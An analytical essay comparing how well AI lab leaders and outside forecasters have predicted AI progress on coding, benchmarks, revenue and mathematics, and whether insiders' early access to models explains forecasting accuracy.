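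### Insiders' hits and misses

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His forecast was far too early if he meant all the code that programmers write, but closer if he meant code at companies like his own. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Few outsiders would have predicted such a steep rise. Still, "more than 80%" would be a strange way to describe a share above 90%, so even Anthropic had probably not reached his first target eight months after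 the latest deadline he gave.

The miss matters because the forecast was due in three to six months, about as long as a lab's usual head start, when early access should have helped most. Amodei could see Anthropic's next model and how quickly his engineers were taking up the current one, and he was still too optimistic. The outcome also depended on people changing how they work and trusting the results, and early access reveals much less about that than about a model's ability to write code.

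Other company leaders have missed short deadlines too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by early September. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Amodei's forecast, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk runs xAI, so all three had access to a frontier lab's unreleased models.

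The ledger contains the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than what most lab employees believe. Its verdicts also depend on what counts as a prediction coming true. Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce looks wrong if that means a visible effect on employment. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and many programmers would say that agents had joined their workforce.

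Insiders have also met a major deadline, OpenAI's September 2026 target for an intern-level research assistant. The company chose the definition, ran the measurements and controlled much of the work, so this is better evidence that OpenAI can plan its own research than that it can predict the field. Still, OpenAI met a target for AI research itself that it had set 11 months ahead, when many outsiders expected much slower progress.

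The evidence doesn't show that insiders forecast best at short range, and some of the clearest misses were short-range forecasts. A proper test would give lab staff and outsiders the same questions, with deadlines from one month to several years away. If insiders forecast better because of their access to internal models, their advantage should be largest on questions due in the first few months and shrink on later ones. Nobody has published such a test. Todd's scoring can't replace it, because the leaders he scored chose their own questions.

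### Accurate forecasts without access

The best comparison is with outsiders who expected fast progress but had no special access. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

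| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

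Some respondents had seen better starting scores, because OpenAI published o3's results while the survey was open. Even so, their forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were very close. Todd made his FrontierMath forecast more than six months later and expected less progress by the end of 2026 than this group had expected by the end of 2025. Access to better models can't explain the difference, because Todd had seen more of them.

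Todd attributes his errors to misreading public information. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower one. He also hadn't appreciated how benchmark scores grow. Progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would next take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that good AI forecasters succeeded because they took steady exponential trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

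Revenue is the only row where private information clearly mattered. The survey gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, as their finance staff would have known. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so roughly 40% of the miss came from the stale starting figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

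Kokotajlo's record comes closest to testing whether people lose their forecasting advantage after leaving a lab. He and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, about a year after he left OpenAI, so any model he had used there was old by then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. They were grading their own work, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

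Kokotajlo had also forecast well before he joined OpenAI. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, he expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. Nardo finds that the technical predictions mostly held up and the political ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo was therefore accurate both before he had inside access and after he lost it, which is the opposite of what the head-start explanation predicts. But he is one person, with friends in the field and an unusual talent for forecasting. Nobody has compared former lab employees as a group with those who stayed, so the explanation's prediction about people who leave is essentially untested.

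Extrapolating public trends doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters but still underestimated progress on several questions about 2026. She had thought it unlikely that any AI would play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old that year, but she acknowledges in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by June a Claude model had finished one in about 50 hours of play. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

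### From benchmarks to automated research

Sceptics can accept all these scores and still reject the insiders' dates, because nobody has yet scored a forecast of fully automated AI research. Insiders who predict benchmarks and revenue correctly for years could be wrong about whether AI can choose a good research question.

The AI Digest survey supports this reply. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland's median AGI date was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about what the scores mean. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI research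 skills on tidy problems with quick feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

Outsiders have also been right about the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there has been none. A forecaster who underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise could reasonably take this as a sign that high scores don't quickly translate into finished work.

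Progress in mathematics is harder for sceptics to dismiss. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which a US institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November, a mathematician using Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Huxiu reported. If someone gives an event even odds within *m* years and thinks it equally likely in every year, the chance that they give it within *t* years is:

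chance = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With *m* at about 29 years and *t* at 1.9, that is about 4%, so the median respondent probably thought a solution by November 2026 was very unlikely. People who publish at top AI conferences made this forecast about original research, and it was off by almost three decades.

But early access couldn't have improved lab staff's forecasts, because in December 2024 the best internal models were far from solving such problems. Almost nobody predicted the result. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Sceptics can also reply that a computer can check a proof but not a choice of research direction.

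Lifland and Kokotajlo have reversed their assessment of the measure closest to automated research, which is how much AI speeds up software research. In February 2026, they judged that the speed-up was behind the pace of *AI 2027*, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, after METR's report, they put it five months ahead of the scenario, so a forecast that had looked too optimistic now looked too cautious.

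Todd's rule for company leaders gives a rough idea of how late OpenAI could be. He found that events promised in six months took six to 18. OpenAI set its target for an automated researcher 29 months ahead. If it took three times that long, the researcher would arrive at the start of 2033, still nine years before the 2023 survey's date for a machine-learning paper. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, though, and if automated research depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the delay could be far longer than the one slow adoption caused for Amodei's prediction. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 will be the first of the labs' major forecasts to reach its date.
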